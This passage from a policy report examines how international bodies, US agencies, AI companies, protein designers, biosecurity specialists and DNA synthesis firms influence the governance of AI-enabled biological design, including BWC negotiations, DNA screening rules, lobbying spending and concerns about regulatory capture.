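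The WHO wanted the group to cover AI, among other fields, but none of the 19 members it names appears to design proteins or build biological AI models. They include the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, biosafety and biosecurity specialists from Egypt, Japan and the Netherlands, and an international lawyer from Tianjin University in China. Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for compulsory safety tests, has probably been the member closest to the debate over these models.

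The guidance the group has helped write contains little about AI. *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024), written by two members, describes the group's purpose as supporting the 2022 framework. Members later advised on WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), which explains what governments, laboratory heads, publishers, companies and others can do. None of its seven questions is about AI. It gives general advice to assess risks regularly, but a developer of a biological model would find nothing on how to test the model or whether to publish its weights.

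AI came up when the WHO met journal publishers and editors on 30 September 2025. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists AI among the difficulties publishers and editors face in handling papers that someone could misuse. This matters to protein designers because journals decide whether authors must release their code, as the argument over AlphaFold 3 showed. The WHO described the participants as publishers and editors, so designers do not seem to have been represented as a separate group.

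### How has AI come up at the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Convention already covers biological weapons designed with AI, because it bans every biological agent and toxin, including those not yet invented, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable type and quantity. But the Convention has no inspectors and no standing group of scientists. Negotiations on a binding system of checks collapsed in 2001.

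In 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. They also decided to develop two new mechanisms, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). One would review science and technology, and the other would help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. The states hoped to finish by the end of 2025. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms control, reports that delegations moved from discussing ideas to drafting text that year, but procedural deadlock kept them from adopting a final report.

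Protein design got the most attention at a rehearsal of science advice for the Biological Weapons Convention. In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, invited 38 people from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to spend two days acting as the Convention's science advisers on AI. The Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that participants considered AI-enabled protein design and synthesis to have "immediate relevance" to the Convention. They worried that someone could use it to design very poisonous proteins, or prions, which are infectious proteins.

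They were fairly measured about the danger, noting that protein design tools did not yet scale up to anything as complex as a virus and that nobody had reported an attempt to make a biological weapon with AI. Some feared that too much regulation would harm biosecurity, and that controlled access to AI tools might limit international cooperation. The second concern is serious at the Convention because the treaty's members also promise to cooperate on peaceful biology, and some importing countries have complained for decades about controls on what they can buy.

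Three people briefed the Trieste meeting: Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham. Jeremias spoke about the treaty, Marivate about uses of AI in South Africa, such as monitoring pests, and Wheeler about an NTI report she had co-written. None of them is known mainly for protein design. Participants suggested that a temporary group of experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI models should study the subject further, which would have given protein designers an obvious way to take part. The organisers had no power to create such a group, and the meeting did not try to make recommendations.

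By August 2026, AI design had begun to exceed the limit on complexity. The working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened its ninth session by mentioning recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between what the technology could do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. States still had no scientific body to consult about the technology, thirty months after Trieste.

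Diplomats could hear about the subject at two side events that week. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, organised them with the Convention's small support staff. RAND presented an index that grades AI tools, including protein design algorithms, by how dangerous they are. It is meant to identify the most dangerous tools early without restricting the rest. Researchers from VERTIC, a non-profit that works on treaty verification, and King's College London had mapped the steps from acquiring an agent to making a weapon, and the signs inspectors might notice at each step. The WHO showed a tool in which governments or institutions answer questions about their safeguards, then receive a risk score and a list of priorities.

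UNIDIR says the speakers at the tools event came from public health, verification, biosecurity research and biotechnology policy, so diplomats were probably learning about protein design tools from people who assess them. This is reasonable for a non-technical audience, but a designer could have said which of the highly graded tools work in the laboratory. Guthrie's reports of the same days describe negotiators arguing over funding, trade restrictions and procedure, and give no sign that anything from the side events entered the text.

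SIPRI reports that in 2025 American diplomats at the UN General Assembly encouraged other countries to join a US-led initiative to use AI for verification. Protein designers might be useful to this effort, because software that looks for suspicious patterns in biological data would need people who understand the data. In the working group, however, the United States has questioned wording about legally binding verification.

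### How would the proposed science body work?

Negotiators have agreed on much of the design. It has three parts:

- **Review Group:** experts from any member state could take part. The group would report to governments every year, and each five-yearly review conference would receive a compilation.
- **Reporting Committee:** up to 25 experts, acting as individuals, would do the more detailed work.
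- **Temporary working groups:** specialists would study a particular topic for a limited time.

A protein designer who wanted a committee seat would first need a government's nomination. Under a proposal gaining support in February 2026, the chair of the mechanism would turn the nominations into a single list for the review conference to adopt. Joining a temporary working group would probably be easier, and it would suit a scientist who could spare a few weeks but not several years.

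Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory publishes the weights of a model that can reliably design new toxins. Under one procedure in the draft, the chair of the mechanism could propose a temporary working group in writing, and it would go ahead unless a government objected. Members would normally get 60 days' notice, though they could agree to meet sooner. Governments might then read the group's findings within a year. Any joint action would need every government's agreement, possibly at the review conference due in 2032, when the weights would have been public for four years.

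### Why do consensus rules blunt expert advice?

A single government can stop the Convention from acting, and under the draft it could also stop scientists from studying some questions. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes disagreements over whether review conferences must choose the science body's broad themes by consensus and who could create a temporary working group. Delegates also asked what would happen if a review conference could not agree on the committee's members. Without another procedure, the committee might have to wait five years.

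Some delegations wanted the scientists to reach consensus in their reports too, although many of these accepted that a report could include differing views. Designers and biosecurity specialists disagree about biological AI models, so a report that needed everyone's agreement would probably contain little about them. Speakers at UNIDIR's event on scientific advice argued that openly recording dissent is legitimate and often more useful. They cited the advisory board of the chemical weapons treaty's organisation, whose 25 members serve as individuals.

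Disputes unrelated to science can also delay the science body. Some delegations want it to have equal prominence with the mechanism for international cooperation, so negotiators have tried to make the two texts mirror each other. A disagreement about trade sanctions, or about who may give money to a trust fund, can therefore hold up both. By the end of the August session, states had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report in formal or informal talks, but no government has to keep to these provisional agreements if the whole document fails.

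There is still a good case for consensus, because the Convention cannot enforce a decision against an unwilling government, and a rule that major countries voted against might achieve very little. Consensus also protects countries with small biotechnology industries from restrictions written mainly by those with large ones. These reasons support requiring agreement on what governments will do more strongly than they support requiring it before scientists can examine a protein model.

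Besides the voting rules, another weakness is that some diplomats seem unfamiliar with how scientific advice works. Several organisations taught this to diplomats before 2022, but diplomats change posts every few years, and Guthrie estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those in the room had been taught it. Scientists often need to tell officials that they have asked the wrong question, but some delegates seemed to think that scientists just answer a government's question and the government then acts.

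The working group's tenth and last planned session is due to open in Geneva on 7 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. It is scheduled to last five days. Guthrie reported that most delegations broadly supported the draft, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conference is due in 2027, but governments have not set the dates.

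### Do the AIxBio Global Forum and IBBIS include designers?

NTI, a private organisation that can invite whom it likes, has brought a few designers into international discussions. In 2024 it held the first meeting of what became the AIxBio Global Forum ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the overlap between AI and biology). NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* says the Forum has more than 25 members and names 19 of them. These 19 come from countries such as Singapore, Jordan, Nigeria, India and China, and most work on biosecurity or policy. Google DeepMind is the only listed employer well known for building protein models.

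The AIxBio Global Forum's most public act was its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, issued in July 2025. Its signatories warned that AI might help someone design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature, possibly within a few years, and called for technical safeguards and better governance. By a generous count, four of the 40 people listed in the statement build biological AI tools or models: George Church of Harvard, Sang Yup Lee of the Korean university KAIST, Mengdi Wang of Princeton and Le Cong of Stanford. Far more were biosecurity specialists. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* adds that funders should consider biosecurity when awarding grants, and that governments should promote good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

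In January 2026, NTI worked out one safeguard in more detail. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposed that developers let only validated users work with the models that add to biosecurity risks. NTI reported that the recommendations drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. Anthony Gitter, whose laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison builds AI models for protein engineering, was one of six people thanked for substantive comments on the draft. This is good evidence that a protein designer was consulted, but he may not have endorsed the recommendations. Sentinel Bio, which also has a member in the Forum, paid for the work.

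Managed access would face the same objection raised at Trieste. A developer in California would have to decide whether to trust a laboratory in Lagos or Tehran that it knew nothing about. If developers refused scientists in poorer countries more often, those countries' governments could reasonably complain at the Convention that safety rules were blocking peaceful research.

In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, started another working group through the Forum. Its participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they will compare ways of testing AI for dangerous biological abilities. NTI explained that results may differ because of how testers set up the model rather than the model itself. The group wants to agree on terms and on the minimum that testers should report.

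This would help officials who read the results. The group separates tests of a model from tests of the larger system around it, tests of its safeguards, and tests of how much it improves a person's performance. For example, a protein model might score very well at predicting viral mutations but give an amateur no practical help. NTI (2026) states that none of these tests measures biological risk directly.

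The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) has a narrower focus, mostly on DNA synthesis. NTI launched it in February 2024 as an independent organisation based in Geneva. UNIDIR reports that IBBIS's free screening software and map of DNA suppliers cover more than 50 regulatory frameworks. Designers benefit as customers because consistent checks make it easier to order DNA across borders, but they don't appear to have a formal role in running IBBIS.

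IBBIS has also worked on ISO 20688-2, an international standard for companies that make genes and longer pieces of DNA. According to Peresson (2025), in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, the standard mentions screening sequences of 50 letters but gives few details. IBBIS is writing more detailed guidance. Governments can refer to a standard like this in their own rules, so working on one may give technical experts more influence than a general statement would. But Peresson also reports that suppliers' use of screening tools varies.

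No government appears to have publicly credited the Forum's statement or its managed access framework with a change in policy. Several members had already held government posts or advised officials, so the Forum could have influenced policy somewhat in private.

### What did the AI summits add?

Governments have discussed biological risk at AI summits since the first one, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The 28 countries that signed its declaration, including China and the United States, named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. The summits deal mostly with general-purpose AI, and biology tends to come up through expert reports and side events, such as the small gathering RAND and NTI held in Paris in February 2025. According to RAND, participants wanted AI and biosecurity experts to exchange warnings without revealing private information.

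The second International AI Safety Report was the main scientific contribution to the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had also signed the Forum's statement, led about 100 contributors. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, describes a "fundamental shift" in AI's role in biological research since the previous year's report. The report focuses on general-purpose AI rather than specialised protein models. India gave more attention to economic development and access to AI, and the summit appears to have produced no commitment on biological models.

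### Which countries' researchers are missing?

None of the 40 people listed under the Forum's statement gave an affiliation in Russia, Iran, Japan or Brazil. The missing Russian and Iranian affiliations matter most at the Convention, because those two governments have raised the objections to the draft. Sanctions and poor political relations probably make it difficult to invite researchers based in either country, but scientific contact is possible, since Kayhan Azadmanesh of the Pasteur Institute of Iran helped to record the Trieste discussions.

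A lack of money and staff keeps others away. Some delegations at the Convention have only one person available, who can't follow several small negotiations at once. In August 2026 a sponsorship programme paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend. The Trieste participants feared that AI could widen the gap between countries, because using it well takes equipment and training that many of them lack.

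Protein designers already have wider contacts than these meetings suggest. Cherian and Hebbeler report that more than 250 experts from over 30 countries supported the March 2024 pledge. But the most powerful biological models come largely from American researchers, and bodies that balance their membership by region will have only a few places for Americans. A 25-person committee chosen that way might include only one or two people who had trained a biological model.

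Regional balance is still worth having because a government without its own scientists in the process would have to rely on another country's explanation of what a protein model can do, and under consensus rules it could block any response it didn't trust. In August, Niger proposed that the science body's membership reflect "equitable geographical representation". The United States was the only delegation that would not accept the compromise wording on geography and gender.

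## Whose expertise carries most weight: AI companies, designers or biosecurity specialists?

The WHO and the negotiators at the Biological Weapons Convention try to balance their advisers by region, but nobody in Washington has to balance AI companies, protein designers and biosecurity specialists, who have very different means of getting heard. Specialists have probably had the most influence on the wording of US biosecurity policy, along with DNA synthesis companies, which can tell officials what a rule would cost. AI companies have far more money and better access, but they seem to use both mostly on other subjects. Designers have had the least direct influence of the four groups, though current policy suits them rather well.

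### What does each group know?

| Group | Knows best | Lacks | Stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | How unreleased models perform, and what users try to do with them | Credibility when they propose rules for their own products | Rules they can meet more easily than their rivals; safeguards that other industries carry out |
| Protein designers | Which tools work, and how often designs fail in the laboratory | Time, staff in Washington and training in assessing threats | Freedom to publish, cheap DNA and research grants |
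| Biosecurity specialists | Who might misuse biology, which laws apply and how to draft new ones | Direct access to unreleased models and to DNA orders | Funding and jobs that depend on officials taking the risk seriously |
| DNA synthesis companies | What customers order, how often screening raises false alarms and what it costs | Any view of what customers do with the DNA, or buy elsewhere | A market in which every competitor has to screen |

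AI companies can see how people use their models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful. An outside specialist could not have found these cases, and the public knows about them because Anthropic chose to publish them.

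Most practical questions need several kinds of knowledge. For example, an official might want to know whether a new protein model would let someone buy a disguised toxin. A biosecurity specialist can say which toxins an attacker might want, a protein designer can say how often redesigned proteins stop working, and DNA companies can run the sequences through their screening software. If the attacker would need a chatbot to operate the protein model, only the chatbot's developer can test unreleased versions. The Microsoft-led study of 2025 was useful partly because it brought AI researchers and DNA companies together.

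### Where do their requests conflict?

All four groups support screening DNA orders, at least in public. They disagree about what else the government should do.

The main conflict is over rules for AI models. Designers' best-known proposals put the controls on DNA synthesis. Specialists usually want controls on both AI models and DNA synthesis, and the report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues makes separate recommendations for general-purpose AI, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Few protein design tools are large enough to count as frontier models, so designers could probably support that plan with little effect on their own work.

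Bettelheim and Owens report that some experts go further and prefer AI built for specific research purposes, such as AlphaFold, to AI agents that plan and act by themselves. This view helps designers because it treats their kind of tool as safer. But an agent can also operate a protein design tool, so the risks of the two are hard to separate.

Limits on open release would burden some groups much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their leading models private, whereas many designers share their work by publishing the weights. AI companies differ on this too, as Nvidia helped develop Evo 2, which was released openly. Restrictions on sensitive data would mostly affect people who train biological models and would have little effect on DNA companies.

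The groups also disagree about computing thresholds. A large AI company can easily report how much computing it used. The Rosetta Commons researchers told NIST that computing power was an especially poor measure for biological models, while the Johns Hopkins specialists wanted to keep a threshold alongside other tests.

Each group wants others to pay for at least some of the measures it supports. Protein designers and biosecurity specialists have asked the government to fund safety tests for biological models. DNA companies want their competitors to pay the same costs they do, and the AI executives who signed the June 2026 letter asked for a rule that would cost their companies almost nothing. Some of the work will fall on people outside all four groups. Kevin Esvelt expects the November 2026 screening policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at universities and other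 institutions, 王 reports.

Current US policy is closest to what protein designers asked for. It puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and Congress has not created broad powers to regulate AI models. Biosecurity specialists got a strict screening policy for people with federal grants, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had wanted every supplier to screen its orders and customers. DNA companies also wanted a law covering the whole market. The match between policy and the designers' requests doesn't show that they persuaded anyone, since leaving models alone was also the easiest course.

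### How much money does each group have behind it?

Organisations that employ federal lobbyists must report their lobbying spending once it passes a certain threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

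Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their lobbying spending fastest. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, puts Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI's at $2.22 million, nearly twice as much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years.

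DNA companies spend far less on lobbying. Twist Bioscience reported $75,000 for the third quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, and only part of that went on screening, since it also covered patents and American competitiveness in synthetic biology. The three AI companies spent roughly $4.7 million in the same quarter, about 60 times as much. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Twist Bioscience Corporation* also lists bills on engineering biology research going back to 2019.

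These totals are a poor guide to influence on biosecurity. Anthropic's main lobbying subjects in the second quarter of 2026 included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress, but the meetings may not have concerned DNA. Twist spent far less but still had a witness at the only hearing on AI and biology, probably because members wanted to hear from someone who runs a screening programme.

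Lobbying disclosures also omit most of what designers and specialists do. The law does not count hearing testimony or replies to public requests for comments as lobbying contacts, and a think tank can publish a report without disclosing anything. No comparable spending figure exists for protein designers. Their universities employ lobbyists, but those lobbyists work on everything from student aid to hospital payments.

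AI companies have put much larger sums into elections. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. One beneficiary was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who lost to a fellow Democrat after a group linked to OpenAI attacked him. Bores had introduced New York's DNA screening bill, which Mehta and Hopkins list among state measures. The fight was about AI regulation, and there is no sign that either side cared about the DNA bill.

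Biosecurity specialists rely mostly on philanthropy for funding. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has made large grants to the Johns Hopkins Center and NTI.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping fund AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute's fellowships. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention towards speculative catastrophes and rules that might help the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were there to promote the funder's agenda. That December, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND had helped with Biden's AI order.

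The reports are good evidence that one funder paid for much of the expertise available to officials, but weaker evidence that it decided what officials did, since the federal government's own advisers had recommended compulsory DNA screening standards in 2006. Concern about the funder's influence is still reasonable, because if most of the people who can explain biosecurity to a senator depend on the same donors, the senator may rarely meet an equally well-informed person who thinks the risk is small.

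The funder Sentinel Bio has been involved at several stages. It helped pay for the Rosetta Commons fellowship and for NTI's work on access to biological AI models. In November 2026 it hired Tessa Alexanian to run its DNA programme. She had built a free screening tool and co-written the Microsoft-led study, and Monrad and colleagues described her as "a key advisor to numerous major policy efforts". They also hoped other fields would learn from DNA screening how to "rapidly iterate policy language before it gets into regulation". Public comments and lobbying reports don't show influence on early drafts.

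### Could screening rules protect the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the companies it regulates at the public's expense. It doesn't require bribery. Officials may depend on a company for information, hope to work there later, or hear from it far more often than from anyone else. The resulting rule can be too weak, or it can be a strict one that large companies can afford and small competitors can't, which is why the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation.

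People who study AI policy mostly worry about weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often such influence occurs.

Earle reports that some members of Congress have the opposite worry about Anthropic, suspecting that it wants safety rules to keep rivals out. Anthropic's $40 million is an exception to the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told the Project On Government Oversight that all the money was on the side of no regulation. AI companies want different things, so their combined spending isn't a measure of which way they are pushing policy.

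Mehta and Hopkins warned in October 2026 that large DNA synthesis suppliers stand to benefit from strict screening requirements because they can comply more easily. They proposed public standards and competition among screening services, and advised against making suppliers use outside screeners before there are reliable ways to test the software. They argued that imposing this requirement too early could shrink the market. They also observed that industry support depends on a law's details, based on confidential conversations with leaders of the IGSC and another screening consortium. Readers therefore can't tell which details the leaders had in mind, though those details could decide which companies benefit.

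AEI published a reply to the capture argument in January 2026. About four companies already control much of the bulk DNA market, mainly because manufacturing is cheaper at scale. Smaller firms tend to sell long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Start-ups often work closely with each customer and could document this with little paperwork. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists interviewed said the biggest cost of screening came from not knowing how much was enough, and a clear federal standard could reduce that cost.

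This is fairly persuasive about the current market, but it applies less to a future company that tries to undercut the big four on ordinary DNA, the competitor they would most like to avoid. Two of the three authors worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a mandate. A mandate would also create business for companies that sell screening software, such as Aclid, one of the firms that endorsed the Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Cotton.

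*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warned that a national screening mandate might send customers to cheaper suppliers abroad that don't have to screen. To prevent this, the Senate bill would cover anyone who sells to people in the United States, but an American agency would find it harder to inspect a supplier in another country.

The November 2026 policy reflects the DNA companies' case in one place. According to NTI, its preamble notes that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. Companies and biosecurity specialists have both made this argument for years, so it's unclear who got it into the text. It is also weak evidence of industry capture, because the policy still lets suppliers that serve only private customers skip screening.

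### Did officials hear from people who doubt the risk?

Some researchers think the biological danger from AI is exaggerated. In January 2024 RAND reported on an exercise in which teams planned mock biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded the same year that research on the subject was at an early stage and often speculative. Others accept that AI can supply information and designs but doubt that an amateur could do the laboratory work.

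The RAND result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because current models are much more capable. Doubts about AI design have also become harder to defend. Bettelheim and Owens write that a Stanford team reported in August 2026 using generative AI to design a synthetic virus not seen in nature. The argument about laboratory skill has held up better, because a skilled team made that virus.

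Experts have become more concerned. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of over 100 people who work on national security. According to Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought that AI had already meaningfully increased the chance of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. But the respondents were security experts, not necessarily biologists, and a survey can't settle a technical question. Anthropic wrote that its five cases were not evidence that an attack made easier by Claude was imminent.

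Officials heard the sceptics' views mostly secondhand. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in November 2026 that some people had played down what AI can currently do in biology, and the June 2026 letter had also acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. None of the witnesses at the ten congressional hearings seems to have appeared mainly to argue that the risk was overstated.

Sceptics may have had little reason to complain, because the federal government has not restricted the models they consider fairly harmless, and they can support DNA screening without changing their minds about AI. Their absence would matter more if Congress considered compulsory tests for biological models. Members would then have to decide how likely misuse is and need to hear from informed people on both sides.

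### Could something other than expertise explain the outcome?

**Protein designers may have little influence because they make little effort to gain it.** They did not reply as a group to the four broad AI notices of 2023 to 2025, and no more than 54 people answered any question in the Rosetta Commons survey. Current rules leave them free to build and publish models, so they have less to gain from lobbying than a DNA company that is losing orders to a competitor.

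This probably explains the shortage of comment letters but is less convincing about appointments. The Rosetta Commons researchers asked NIST for fellowships and paid advisory roles, and the Johns Hopkins Center complained that developers of biological models were largely missing from the government's task force. Agencies don't publish how many designers have turned officials down, so it is unclear whether designers lacked interest or invitations.

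**Screening may have won because it suits all the main groups involved.** DNA companies, biological engineers, biosecurity specialists and AI executives have all endorsed it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Senate bill for setting standards that many leading companies already follow. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argued that a mandate would give companies that meet US standards an advantage over those that don't. Mehta and Hopkins consider it relatively rare for an industry to support requirements on itself.

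Broad support explains why officials chose screening over more divisive measures, but it doesn't explain the timing. Private organisations had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, as Epstein and colleagues recount, but the government relied on voluntary guidance until 2024. Support also hasn't been enough to pass a law covering the whole market. AEI cites a British analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening, yet the Senate bill is still in committee. Presidents could make screening a condition of research grants without a vote in Congress, which may be a large part of why that requirement succeeded.

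**Security politics may have decided the policy, with experts supplying the reasons afterwards.** Mehta and Hopkins point out that in 2021 US intelligence agencies said publicly for the first time that North Korea had developed and produced biological weapons agents. Warnings about Russia, China and Iran followed from 2022. The discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, brought more calls for action. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and lost most of the White House's biosecurity staff, but he kept the link between research funding and screening. If a few advisers had been responsible for that link, it would more likely have disappeared when they left.

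However, warnings about hostile states don't lead naturally to a rule about DNA orders, because a state with a weapons programme could make its own DNA. Officials also had to be persuaded that individuals and small groups were a danger, and that DNA suppliers could help stop them. Specialists had been making that case since the early 2000s. People who knew the subject had also written earlier versions of several detailed requirements, such as the DNA companies' own rule that records be kept for eight years.
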